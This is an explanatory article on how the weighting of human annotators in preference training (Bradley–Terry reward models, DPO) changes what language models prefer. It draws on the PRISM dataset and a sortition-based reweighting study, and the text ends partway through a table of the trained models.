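# How the weighting of annotators changes what preference-trained language models prefer

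## How annotator weights enter a reward model

Developers usually train a language model in stages. The model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, then to imitate answers that people wrote, and finally to give answers that people judge to be better. Researchers call this last stage reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or, more loosely, preference training. The judgments come from annotators, who are contractors, crowdworkers or sometimes ordinary users. Annotators disagree, and training merges their judgments into a single signal, so each annotator has some influence on the finished model. An annotator weight is the factor by which one person's judgments count in training. Some researchers set these weights deliberately, for instance to make a pool of annotators resemble a country's population. More often the weights result from decisions that nobody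 thought of as weighting, such as where to advertise the job or how much work to give each person.

### From choices to scores

A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a record of which one an annotator preferred. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give an example from the PRISM dataset. The prompt was a question about who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. Developers collect comparisons like this because most people find it easier to compare two answers than to write a perfect one.

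A reward model turns such pairs into scores. Engineers usually build it from a pretrained language model by removing the final output layer and adding one that produces a single number, $r(x, y)$, for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. They then adjust the model until preferred responses score higher than rejected ones. To say how much higher, they need an assumption about how scores relate to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

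$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A score gap of 0 means an even chance of preferring either response, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance of preferring the higher-scoring one, and a gap of 2 means 88%. The training loss for one pair, as *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) writes it, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the choice the annotator made:

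$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big).$$

The loss is about 0.13 if the preferred response leads by 2 points and about 2.13 if it trails by 2 points.

The formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged. It also has no term for who made the choice. Liu and colleagues point out that it assumes all annotators share one preference mechanism, so a reward model can only treat disagreement as noise around a common score. That is often wrong. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which found disagreement in more than 30% of the examples and attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to plain annotation error.

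Once the reward model exists, developers train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. Its derivation starts from the best possible solution to the penalized problem, which has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

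Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model gives response $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels when one subtracts their rewards, and the Bradley–Terry loss becomes a loss on the language model itself:

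$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right).$$

Either way training minimizes a sum of losses, one per preference pair, and annotator weights enter through that sum.

### The loss with a weight for each person

Suppose annotator $i$ supplied $N_i$ pairs and has weight $w_i$. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, write the weighted loss as

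$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i}\sum_i w_i \left(\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j \in \text{pairs of } i} \ell_j(\theta)\right),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the model. The inner bracket is one person's average loss. Dividing by $N_i$ removes the advantage of having judged more pairs, and $w_i$ then sets how much that person counts. With every $w_i$ equal to 1, each annotator has the same say, which Sana and colleagues describe as "one person, one voice". Another way to read the formula is as a lottery: draw an annotator with probability proportional to $w_i$, then draw one of that person's pairs at random.

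Most training code does something simpler. It averages the loss over all pairs and never looks at who supplied them. This is unweighted pooling, and the name misleads, because the plain average over $N$ pairs equals

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \ell_j(\theta) = \sum_i \frac{N_i}{N} \left(\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j \in \text{pairs of } i} \ell_j(\theta)\right),$$

the weighted loss with $w_i = N_i$. Pooling therefore weights people by how much they worked. If nine annotators supply 10 pairs each and a tenth supplies 110, the tenth person holds 55% of the weight. There is no neutral option to fall back on: someone who objects to reweighting annotators by age or country, on the ground that it tampers with the data, is defending a weighting by output.

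Normalizing the loss within small batches weakens the annotator weights. Sana and colleagues give each pair from annotator $i$ the weight $w_i/N_i$ and divide each batch's weighted loss by the sum of its weights, which keeps training steps about as large as in ordinary DPO. But in a batch of one pair the weight cancels, and in a very small batch it partly cancels, so training moves closer to unweighted pooling. Sana and colleagues reduce this problem by summing the weights over all the devices that share a training step, which makes the batch larger.

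### Where the weights come from

Recruitment produces the most drastic weights, because anyone who isn't recruited has weight zero and no later correction can raise it. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) report that 28 people supplied more than 80% of the feedback in the preference data that Bai and colleagues published in 2022. All 28 lived in the United States and none was 55 or older. Weight also depends on how much feedback each person supplies. Under unweighted pooling, those 28 people hold more than 80% of the weight, however many others took part.

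The number of pairs an annotator contributes also depends on how researchers make the pairs. When annotators rate responses on a scale, Sana and colleagues pair any two responses from the same turn of a conversation that received different scores. Four responses with four different scores yield six pairs, and two responses with different scores yield one. An annotator who gives every response the same score contributes no pairs, so their ratings aren't used in training. A one-point difference on a 100-point scale counts as much as a 90-point difference.

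A familiar way to weight annotators is to set explicit targets, as pollsters routinely do. If a group makes up 10% of the population and 30% of the annotators, each annotator in that group gets weight 10/30. Xu and colleagues recommend this correction, called poststratification, together with recruitment quotas. Sana and colleagues take their weights from a simulated lottery like those that select the members of citizens' assemblies. Rescaling each person's ratings to a common range also changes how much influence each person has if the method uses the size of rating differences and not only their direction.

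Other schemes weight preference pairs, which indirectly weights the annotators who judged them. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) starts from a general reward model and pairs judged by annotators in a minority group. To reduce the influence of outliers, it gives a pair less weight when the general model scores the rejected response above the chosen one. As a result, the people who disagree most with the general model count least, although the method is meant to learn what is distinctive about them. Models of annotator reliability have a similar effect. Liu and colleagues describe a version of Bradley–Terry that multiplies the score gap by a rationality parameter for each annotator. When two responses score about the same, an annotator with parameter 2 influences the scores twice as much as one with parameter 1. The parameter is meant to capture care or expertise,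 but it works as a weight, and a model that assumes a single set of tastes can treat unusual tastes as unreliability.

### A vote that changes sides

Suppose 100 annotators each compare two responses, A and B, to the same prompt once. Seventy belong to group 1, whose members prefer A with probability 45%, and thirty belong to group 2, whose members prefer A with probability 75%. If all annotators have equal weight, the expected share preferring A is 0.7 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.54.

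Let $\Delta$ be the score gap between A and B, and $p$ the weighted share of annotators who prefer A. The loss for this prompt, $-p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-\Delta)$, is smallest when $\sigma(\Delta) = p$, so $\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the logit of $p$. For $p = 0.54$, the gap is 0.16 and the reward model ranks A above B. Suppose we reweight the annotators to match the population the model will serve, which is 90% group 1 and 10% group 2. Each member of group 1 gets weight 90/70 and each member of group 2 gets 10/30. The share for A falls to 48% and the gap becomes −0.08, so the model ranks B above A even though no annotator's preference changed.

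| Weight on group 1 / group 2 | Weighted share for A | Fitted score gap | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 60% | 0.41 | 84 |
| 70 / 30 (everyone equal) | 54% | 0.16 | 100 |
| 83.3 / 16.7 | 50% | 0 | 92 |
| 90 / 10 | 48% | −0.08 | 84 |
| 100 / 0 | 45% | −0.20 | 70 |

If group 2 holds a share $s$ of the weight, A's share of the vote is $0.45 + 0.30s$, which passes one half at $s = 1/6$. Below that, B wins. If the groups had preferred A at 85% and 95%, they would still differ, but no weighting of the two could put B ahead. Reweighting can flip the order only when the two groups' majorities disagree, and a moderate change of weights can flip it only if the pooled vote is also close. Moving 20 points of weight between groups that differ by 30 points shifts the vote by 6 points, which is more than the 4-point margin here. Reweighting by group will do very little on a prompt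 where almost everyone prefers the accurate answer, such as the one about the South African president.

Reward gaps as small as 0.16 or −0.08 can matter, depending on how strongly the next stage of training optimizes the reward. If the reference model gives A and B equally often, the closed form above with $\beta = 0.1$ leads to A in 83% of answers for the gap of 0.16 and in 31% for the gap of −0.08. Some systems instead use best-of-N sampling, which generates many candidate responses and returns the one with the highest score. Choosing between A and B, such a system would always return A under one weighting and B under the other.

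In the example, 100 people vote on the same pair, but many preference datasets, including PRISM, have one annotator per prompt. If a reward model could fit each of these pairs in isolation, it would widen the score gap in the annotator's favor without limit, and the weight would change only the speed. Weights affect the result because the model shares its parameters across prompts, so one person's choice on a question about religion changes the scores of answers to similar questions from others. Kirk and colleagues found a cluster of similar prompts in PRISM around "Does God exist?" with seven religious and seven irreligious participants. Within such clusters, people's preferences still differed although the question was the same. How a given reward model carries a weight from one prompt to the next is hard to predict from arithmetic, so researchers have to train the models to find out.

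### What reweighting costs, and how to see its effect

Unequal weights waste data. If one annotator has ten times the weight of another, the result depends heavily on that person's quirks. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which is roughly the number of equally weighted people who would give an equally precise average. In the 90/10 example the weights add up to 100 and their squares to about 119, so $n_{\text{eff}} = 10{,}000/119 = 84$ out of 100. The 50/50 weighting costs exactly as much and moves the vote the other way. For the ten annotators under unweighted pooling, with one person supplying 110 of the 200 pairs, the effective sample size is 3.1.

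Sampling error could also have produced the flip. With 100 annotators, the standard error of a 54% share is about 5 points, so a second draw of 100 people from the same groups could easily have favored B without any reweighting. With an effective sample of 84, the standard error is about 5.5 points. Weights can change the outcome when a vote is close, but a modest sample is then too small to establish which response the groups prefer.

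To check a reward model, researchers measure its pair accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which it scores the preferred response higher. Where annotators disagree, pair accuracy can't reach 100%. On the example prompt, a model that ranks A first is right for 54% of the pooled annotators, and no model that gives each response a single score can do better. Pooled accuracy also hides differences between groups. If the model ranks B first instead, accuracy rises from 45% to 55% for group 1 and falls from 75% to 25% for group 2. Test sets also weight annotators, for the same reasons training sets do, so a reweighted model can be less accurate on pooled test pairs but more accurate for the population it was trained for.

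Training is partly random. The random seed, the number that starts the computer's pseudo-random number generator, determines such things as the order of the pairs and the starting values of the new scoring layer. Two runs with identical data and different seeds produce somewhat different models, and these differences are called training noise. A model trained with annotator weights will therefore differ from one trained without them even if the weights have no effect, so the comparison is informative only when the gap is larger than a change of seed produces.

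### PRISM

Most experiments on annotator weights require a record of who gave each rating, and PRISM was built to provide one. Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking participants, born in 75 countries and living in 38, on the crowdwork platform Prolific in November and December 2023. Each participant filled in a survey about their age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, work and country, and about how AI models should behave. All but 104 then had conversations with 21 language models, nine open-access and twelve commercial. The dataset has 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored responses, and a pseudonymous identifier links every score to the participant's survey answers.

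Participants were asked to hold six conversations: two on anything, two about something that mattered to their values, and two on a subject that people around them disagree about. In the opening turn, up to four models answered, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The system stored the slider position as a number from 1 to 100, which the participant did not see. The highest-rated model alone continued the conversation, giving two answers per turn. These tended to be more alike than the opening answers and to receive closer scores.

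This design limits how much the number of pairs varies between people. With four distinct scores in the opening turn and two in each later one, six conversations of two turns give 42 pairs and six conversations of ten turns give 90, so unweighted pooling counts a participant at the upper extreme about twice as much as one at the lower. Recruitment skews the data more, since 48% of the participants live in the United States or the United Kingdom, 65% describe themselves as White, and 99% of the text is in English. South Africa was the only African country where anyone passed the platform's screening, which limits what a weight on "Africa" can represent.

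The American and British groups are large because Kirk and colleagues wanted a sample from each country that matched the census on age, ethnicity and gender. They planned for 300 people per country and ended with 386 in the United States and 341 in the United Kingdom. The match was imperfect. Their correction drops people to bring the proportions closer, leaving 230 Americans and 243 Britons, but the American sample still has too many White participants and the British one too few people over 65.

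Another weakness is that the 21 models behind PRISM gave participants very similar answers to choose from. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, replaced PRISM's human choices with those of an AI judge that always favored one value, such as traditional over secular answers, which amounts to giving one viewpoint all the weight. They then trained language models on the result. With PRISM's original responses, the trained models beat their untrained versions on that value at a rate close to chance. When the candidate responses instead came from a model instructed to make them diverse, the rate rose to around 70–90%. Reweighting annotators can only change what a model learns where the responses differ, so a small effect of reweighting on PRISM may be due more to the similarity of the answers than to agreement among the participants.

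### Why few public datasets will do

An experiment of this kind needs an identifier for each annotator, some facts about that person, and enough people to form groups. Most public datasets lack at least one of these. Xu and colleagues observe that the major ones either have a single annotator per item or merge several annotators' judgments into one label. HelpSteer2 at first included only the average score of five annotators, and a later update added individual scores. Zhang and colleagues count 169,352 comparisons in the dataset of Bai and colleagues, which does not identify who made each one. They count 27,172 in PRISM, one per conversation turn, with a median of 19 per person.

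Zhang and colleagues released a larger alternative, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At least ten annotators judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can reweight actual votes on the same responses, as in the example with groups 1 and 2. Developers' own preference data are mostly unavailable. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Chalkidis, which found that after 2022 the makers of major models almost entirely stopped reporting who their annotators were.

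## Choosing among existing models with different samples of people

Kirk and colleagues used PRISM for two experiments that change whose ratings count without training a model. In the first, they ranked the 21 models by participants' ratings, then recomputed the ranking for particular groups. In the second, a sample of participants picked a favorite model, and the researchers measured how well it suited everyone else. They offered this as a substitute for a more expensive experiment, which would train a model on the ratings of, say, 100 American men and measure how well it serves American women.

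### Ranking by a random walk

The ranking uses only the opening turn of each conversation, where up to four randomly chosen models answered the same prompt. Some participants had more conversations of one type than another, so Kirk and colleagues kept an equal number of unguided, values and controversy conversations from each person. This left 6,669 conversations by 1,246 people. They ranked the models with Pairwise Rank Centrality, a four-step method that builds on the one Negahban, Oh and Shah (2012) proposed in *Rank Centrality* for turning pairwise contests into scores.

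1. Turn the ratings into matches. Four rated answers make six matches, and the higher rating wins. If two ratings lie within 5 points of each other, both models get a win.
2. For each pair of models $i$ and $j$, compute $p_{ij}$, the share of their matches that $j$ won. Every model starts with one win in hand, so that a thin record doesn't produce a share of exactly 0 or 1.
3. Imagine a walker who stands at one model, draws a challenger at random from the other 20, moves to the challenger with probability $p_{ij}$, and otherwise stays put.
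4. Let the walk run. The share of time that the walker spends at each model settles to a fixed value wherever the walk began, and that value is the model's score.

In symbols, the walker's chance of moving from $i$ to $j$ and the scores $\pi$ are

$$P_{ij} = \frac{p_{ij}}{20}\ \ (j \neq i), \qquad P_{ii} = 1 - \sum_{j \neq i} P_{ij}, \qquad \pi_j = \sum_i \pi_i P_{ij}.$$

*Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-K Ranking* (2017) uses the same construction, with a general constant in place of 20. In a small example with three models, each step has two possible challengers. A beats B in 60% of matches and C in 70%, and B beats C in 60%. From A, the walker moves to B with probability ½ × 0.4 = 0.2 and to C with probability ½ × 0.3 = 0.15. Solving the equations for all three models gives scores of about 0.48 for A, 0.32 for B and 0.21 for C.

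If choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with scores $r_i$, then $\pi_i$ becomes proportional to $e^{r_i}$ as the number of matches grows without limit, because the walker then crosses from $i$ to $j$ as often as from $j$ to $i$. So the ranking resembles a reward model that gives each language model one score and ignores the prompt and the wording of the answer.

Kirk and colleagues had practical reasons for preferring a method based on shares of wins to Elo, the rating system from chess. Some models failed to respond more often than others and so appeared in fewer matches, which matters less with this method. Elo scores also depend on the order of the matches and can't be compared across subsets of participants.

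### Shifts by region and by type of conversation

Kirk and colleagues grouped participants by region of birth, treating the United States and the United Kingdom as separate groups. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 ranked 4 places lower among people born in the United States, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 ranked 7 places lower among those born in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked 7 places higher among those born in Africa. Rankings also varied with the type of conversation. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, ranked high in controversy conversations but not in unguided ones, and Claude 2 did the opposite.

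The regional groups are small and oddly composed. PRISM has 338 participants born in the United States, 118 born in Africa and 60 born in Asia, before the balancing step removed some of them. Of the African participants, 91 come from South Africa. The Asian participants come from 15 countries and territories, with at most nine from any one, so it is hard to say whose preferences the Asian ranking represents. Kirk and colleagues also chose these shifts as striking examples from many combinations of model and group, so the examples overstate how far a typical model moves.

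### What 100 people can settle

To see whether a random group would move the models just as far, Kirk and colleagues drew 100 participants at random, computed the scores, and repeated this 1,000 times. The scores varied so much between draws that the ten best models came out nearly level. With samples of ten people, almost any model could rank near the top, and the ranking steadied as the sample grew. The table gives the average amount of data in each draw. The last column is simple arithmetic that treats matches as independent, which is a little optimistic because one person judges several.

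| People drawn | Matches per pair of models | People rating each model | Standard error of a 50% win share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 6 | 50 points |
| 50 | 7 | 32 | 19 points |
| 100 | 14 | 63 | 13 points |
| 500 | 67 | 317 | 6 points |
| 1,246 (all) | 168 | 791 | 4 points |

A model's rank depends on its record against all 20 others, which is steadier than its record against any one of them. Participants rated each model about once on average, so a group of $n$ people supplies about $n$ ratings per model. If an answer's place among the four were random, its share of matches won would have a standard deviation of 0.37, and the group's average would have a standard error of $0.37/\sqrt{n}$. This standard error is about 5 percentage points for the 60 Asians, 3.5 for the 118 Africans and 2 for the 338 Americans. The top model, Cohere's Command, won 71% of its matches on average, and a middling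 model wins about half. If the upper half of the table is evenly spaced, neighboring models are therefore about 2 points apart.

By that estimate, Llama's drop of seven places in Asia is about three standard errors. With 21 models and several groups of 60 people or fewer, a shift of that size could easily occur somewhere by chance. Mistral's gain in Africa and PaLM 2's drop in the United States are each about four standard errors and are harder to attribute to chance. But the estimate fails if models in the middle of the ranking have similar scores, since a point or two would then move a model several places, and Kirk and colleagues did find the middle ranks the least stable. A direct test would draw 60 random participants many times and count how often any model moved seven places. Kirk and colleagues report the random draws as spreads of scores and the regional results as single ranks,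 so they don't make that comparison.

Rankings based on far more votes can also be fragile. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) looked for the few votes whose removal would change a ranking most. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two anonymous models, dropping 0.003% of the votes changed the top model. This is a worst case, since the researchers chose which votes to drop, but it means that which model ranks first can depend on a handful of people.

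A study with more participants gives some evidence that group differences are real. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom compare 28 newer models in conversations of at least three turns. They collected about 24,000 comparisons, fewer than the 35,320 matches in the PRISM ranking, but from almost twenty times as many people. A model's rank within a group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over; in Britain it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups. Their statistical model pulls group estimates toward the overall average, which should reduce shifts due to noise. The study covered only two countries,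 so it can't be used to check PRISM's regional shifts, and its participants also chose their own topics.

### One group chooses for everyone

In PRISM's other experiment, which Kirk and colleagues call a welfare analysis, a sample of people selects one model and the whole population has to use it. They drew the samples in seven ways from the American participants, with replacement:

- 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the full, roughly representative sample;
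- 100 men;
- 100 White people;
- 100 people aged 45 or over.

Each sample chose the model that scored highest among its members, by either mean rating or mean choice. Kirk and colleagues then used the same measure to see how much four populations liked that model: all the Americans, the non-male, the non-White and those under 45. Mean rating is the average score people gave the model in opening turns. Mean choice is how often a person rated the model highest in conversations where it appeared, averaged across people.

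Repeating the draw many times gives each sampling scheme a distribution of outcomes, and the researchers compared these distributions by first-order stochastic dominance. Let $F_A(t)$ be the probability that scheme A leads to welfare of $t$ or less. Scheme A dominates scheme B if

$$F_A(t) \leq F_B(t) \quad \text{for every } t.$$

Suppose that scheme A picks a model rated 70 with probability 0.8 and a model rated 60 otherwise, while scheme B picks the better of the same two models with probability 0.6. Then A dominates B, because its risk of ending up with the model rated 60 is 20% instead of 40%. A scheme that always picked a model rated 65 would neither dominate A nor be dominated by it, because it would avoid the worse outcome but give up the better one. Dominance is a strict standard, and anyone who prefers higher welfare should prefer the dominant scheme, whatever their attitude to risk.

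Larger representative samples appeared to dominate smaller ones, as expected, since a sample of ten people provides about six raters per model. Sampling 100 men was worse for the American population than sampling 100 representative people. In general, sampling from one group tended to lower the welfare of people outside it. The White-only sample appeared to dominate the representative sample for the population as a whole, while leaving non-White Americans worse off. This is probably because most of the population is White, so 100 White participants identify the majority's favorite model more reliably than a mixed sample of the same size. Someone choosing a sampling scheme to maximize average welfare could therefore have favored the White-only sample.

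The losses outside the sampled group are probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers use the same people's ratings to choose the model and to judge the choice. A representative sample of 100 includes many of the women whose welfare the researchers measure, while a sample of men includes none. Even if men and women had identical tastes, chance variation in the women's ratings would therefore favor the model chosen using the representative sample. Using half the participants to choose the model and the other half to judge it would remove this advantage. The comparison between White-only and representative samples for the whole population is less affected.

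No model was most people's first choice. The model with the highest mean choice among Americans came first in only 45% of the conversations where it appeared, usually against three rivals. That is well above the 25% expected from picking at random, but the figure could only be lower against all 20 rivals at once. The measure is also flawed because the highest-rated model continued the conversation. A participant might have rated an offensive or quirky model highly because they expected a more entertaining chat, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

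### Taste or subject matter

Participants wrote their own prompts, so two groups can rank models differently because they like different answers or because they asked about different things. Kirk and colleagues found that Americans asked about abortion more often than others did. If PaLM 2 answers questions about abortion badly, it will drop in the American ranking even if Americans and Africans would rate every answer alike.

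The main control is equalizing the three conversation types, but it is coarse, since "controversy" covers both gun laws and Brexit. To see how much topics differed within types, Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening prompts into 22 clusters and regressed each topic on participants' gender, age, region, ethnicity and religion, holding conversation type fixed. They found that 11% of the coefficients were significant, at a threshold where chance would produce 1%. Older people asked more about elections and travel, and Black participants asked less about climate change than White ones. The effects are real but scattered, and people from different backgrounds often asked much the same question.

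*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) also found that topics differ between groups in PRISM; racism, for instance, comes up less with White and non-religious users. It also compared a model's answers after different conversations, and they differed more between users who had discussed different topics than between users who had discussed the same one. These are differences in models' answers, not in people's preferences, but they show how much of an apparent group difference can come from the topic.

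The cleanest check compares ratings of the same text. In 40 cases, at least two PRISM participants rated the same answer to the same prompt, and their highest and lowest scores were 35 points apart on average. When one participant rated identical answers twice, the average gap was under 6 points and the median was 1. So people disagree about the same text far more than one person's inconsistency would explain. But many of these exchanges were greetings, most had only two raters, and some of the gap comes from people using the slider differently. Eight people scored the same reply to "hello" anywhere from 21 to 100. The cases are also too few to show whether groups disagree. Kirk and colleagues tried to compare men's and women's ratings of each model on each topic, but many model–topic combinations had few raters.

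Other choices in the analysis matter less. Raw scores and scores rescaled within each person gave almost identical rankings. Different ways of combining votes gave rankings with a Kendall correlation of 0.8 to 1.0, where 1 means the same order. The welfare results looked similar for British participants and when the researchers statistically imputed missing ratings. But none of these checks separates differences in taste from differences in topic, and Kirk and colleagues say the welfare experiment alone can't either.

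### From choosing a model to training one

These results concern a choice among finished models, and changing the mix of annotators could matter more or less in training. Changing the panel either leaves the winning model in place or replaces it with one that differs in style, knowledge, caution and length all at once, whereas reweighting the training data shifts a reward model's scores by degrees. A trained model can also answer differently depending on the prompt, while a panel has to choose one of 21 existing models for all prompts. Two groups might rank the models the same way and still want opposite answers to a question about abortion, because their disagreements cancel out over many prompts. Training could pick up this difference even though the rankings don't show it.

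Ranks can also change for reasons that have little to do with values. In a regression on about 30,000 opening answers, Kirk and colleagues found that 100 extra characters were associated with 2.7 more points, a list with 7 more and a refusal with 9 fewer. These features explain only 6% of the variation in scores, but a reward model can learn them from almost anyone's ratings. If the groups share a preference for longer answers, reweighting won't change what the model learns about length. Zhang and colleagues also found that PRISM's candidate answers are very similar, so a group's favorite among the 21 models is weak evidence of what training on its ratings would produce.

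The sampling noise carries over more directly. A reward model trained on 100 people learns the chance quirks of that sample along with their tastes, and giving a regional group of 60 a large weight spreads its quirks to the model everyone uses. The welfare experiment also shows why training studies should measure results separately for the people left out. Under the White-only panel, the average over the whole population improved while non-White Americans lost.

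## Weighting PRISM annotators to match the United States population

Kirk and colleagues varied who chose among finished models. In an experiment published in February 2026, Sana and colleagues instead trained new models on PRISM and varied how much each participant counted. Their method, Democratic Preference Optimization (DemPO), weights the participants so that together they resemble the adult population of the United States. The researchers then judged the trained models by a set of rules for AI that a separate sample of Americans had written.

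The unweighted pool differs considerably from the United States population. *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up study with 530 participants, reports that half of the original 1,500 were under 35, 7.1% were 65 or over, 8.1% were Black and 8.1% were Hispanic. About a fifth of American adults are 65 or over, so participants of that age would need almost three times the average weight to correct for age alone. Correcting several attributes at once is harder. Each person belongs to an age group, an ethnic group and an education group, so raising the weight of one group changes the totals of the others. Sana and colleagues handled this with a lottery that organizers of citizens' assemblies already use.

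### Quotas and the LEXIMIN lottery

Sortition means choosing decision-makers by lot. A citizens' assembly is a panel of ordinary people chosen this way to discuss a policy question and make recommendations. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual procedure. Organizers invite thousands of people at random, and typically 2 to 5% accept. Some groups, such as college graduates, are overrepresented among the volunteers, so the organizers set quotas, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40. An algorithm then draws a panel that meets every quota.

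Quotas force the algorithm to give volunteers from scarce groups a better chance of a seat. Older algorithms made the chances far more unequal than the quotas required, because they added members one at a time by a rule of thumb. In one real pool of 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats, the average chance was 6.4%, but the older algorithm gave at least one volunteer a chance of 0.03% or less. Flanigan and colleagues wrote a replacement, LEXIMIN, which raised the lowest chance in that pool to 2.6%. LEXIMIN makes the lowest chance as high as the quotas allow, then the second lowest, and so on. It starts from a few valid panels, computes the fairest lottery over them, and adds the panel that would improve fairness most. It repeats this until no further panel helps, then outputs a list of panels with a probability for each. A volunteer's inclusion probability, $\pi_i$, is the total probability of the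 panels that include them.

Suppose ten people volunteer for a panel of four. Seven have a degree and three don't, and each group includes one person over 65. The quotas require exactly two people without a degree and exactly one person over 65. Let $q$ be the probability that the older member is the one without a degree. The older graduate is then chosen with probability $1-q$, and each of the six younger graduates with probability $(1+q)/6$. Raising $q$ raises the younger graduates' chances and lowers the older graduate's. The lowest chance any volunteer has is therefore as high as possible when these two probabilities are equal, at $q = 5/7$.

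| Volunteer | Number in pool | Chance of a seat, $q = 1/2$ | Chance of a seat, $q = 5/7$ (LEXIMIN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 65, no degree | 1 | 50% | 71% |
| Under 65, no degree | 2 | 75% | 64% |
| Over 65, degree | 1 | 50% | 29% |
| Under 65, degree | 6 | 25% | 29% |

Both lotteries meet the quotas exactly, but the older graduate counts for little more than half as much under LEXIMIN as under the other lottery. With a single attribute, any lottery that meets the quotas and treats members of the same group equally gives each person the usual weight, their group's population share divided by its pool share. With several attributes, many sets of weights meet the same quotas, so choosing among them requires another criterion.

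LEXIMIN chooses probabilities to be fair to the volunteers, who want a seat and should have a decent chance of getting one. That reason applies less obviously to weighting paid annotators, whose data will train a model for other people. LEXIMIN also raises low probabilities "without regard for high probabilities" (*Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, 2024), so a few people with rare combinations of attributes can end up with very large weights.

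Sana and colleagues applied LEXIMIN to the PRISM participants who had rated responses. They set quotas on seven attributes, taking targets from the census for most and from surveys for those the census doesn't cover, such as religion. Each group's share of the panel could differ from its target by up to a tenth of the target, and ambiguous categories had no quota. The panel had 145 people, so participants had on average about a 10% chance of being selected. The one panel they drew met every quota, and no group with a quota was more than 4.4 percentage points from its target.

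### Why weighting everyone equals an average panel

An experimenter can use the lottery in two ways: draw a panel and train only on its members' preference pairs, or keep everybody and weight each person by inclusion probability. Sana and colleagues prove that the two agree on average. Let $L_i(\theta)$ be the average loss on person $i$'s pairs. The loss for a panel $S$ of $k$ people gives each member an equal say:

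$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{panel}}(\theta \mid S) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in S} L_i(\theta).$$

One can write the same sum over the whole pool by multiplying each $L_i$ by an indicator that equals 1 if person $i$ is on the panel and 0 otherwise. Only the indicators depend on the draw, and the average value of an indicator is the inclusion probability. Averaging over the lottery therefore gives

$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{panel}}(\theta \mid S)\big] = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \pi_i L_i(\theta) = \frac{\sum_i \pi_i L_i(\theta)}{\sum_i \pi_i}.$$

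The last step holds because every panel has exactly $k$ members, so the inclusion probabilities add up to $k$. The result is the weighted loss with $w_i = \pi_i$. No probability can exceed 1, which limits how uneven the weights can be, so the effective sample size is at least 145, the size of the panel, and probably well above it.

The equality concerns the loss at given parameters, averaged over all the panels that the lottery could draw. Training with the weights resembles drawing a fresh panel at every step, whereas a model trained on one panel sees the same 145 people throughout and learns their quirks. Both approaches target the same population, but the weighted one uses ten times as many pairs. If representing Americans were all that mattered, one would expect the weighted model to do at least as well as a typical panel model.

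### Five models

Sana and colleagues used three of Meta's open-weight Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters (1B, 3B and 8B). They chose versions trained only to predict text, because versions tuned to follow instructions would already reflect other people's preferences. For each size, they compared the original model with four versions trained by DPO.

| Model | Pairs | People | How the pairs count | Uses of each pair |
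|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | none | none | n/a | n/a |
| Unweighted | 57,750 | 1,394 | every pair equally | 2 |
| Weighted | 57,750 | 1,394 | each person by inclusion probability | 2 |
| Panel | 5,737 | 145 | every panel member equally | about 20 |
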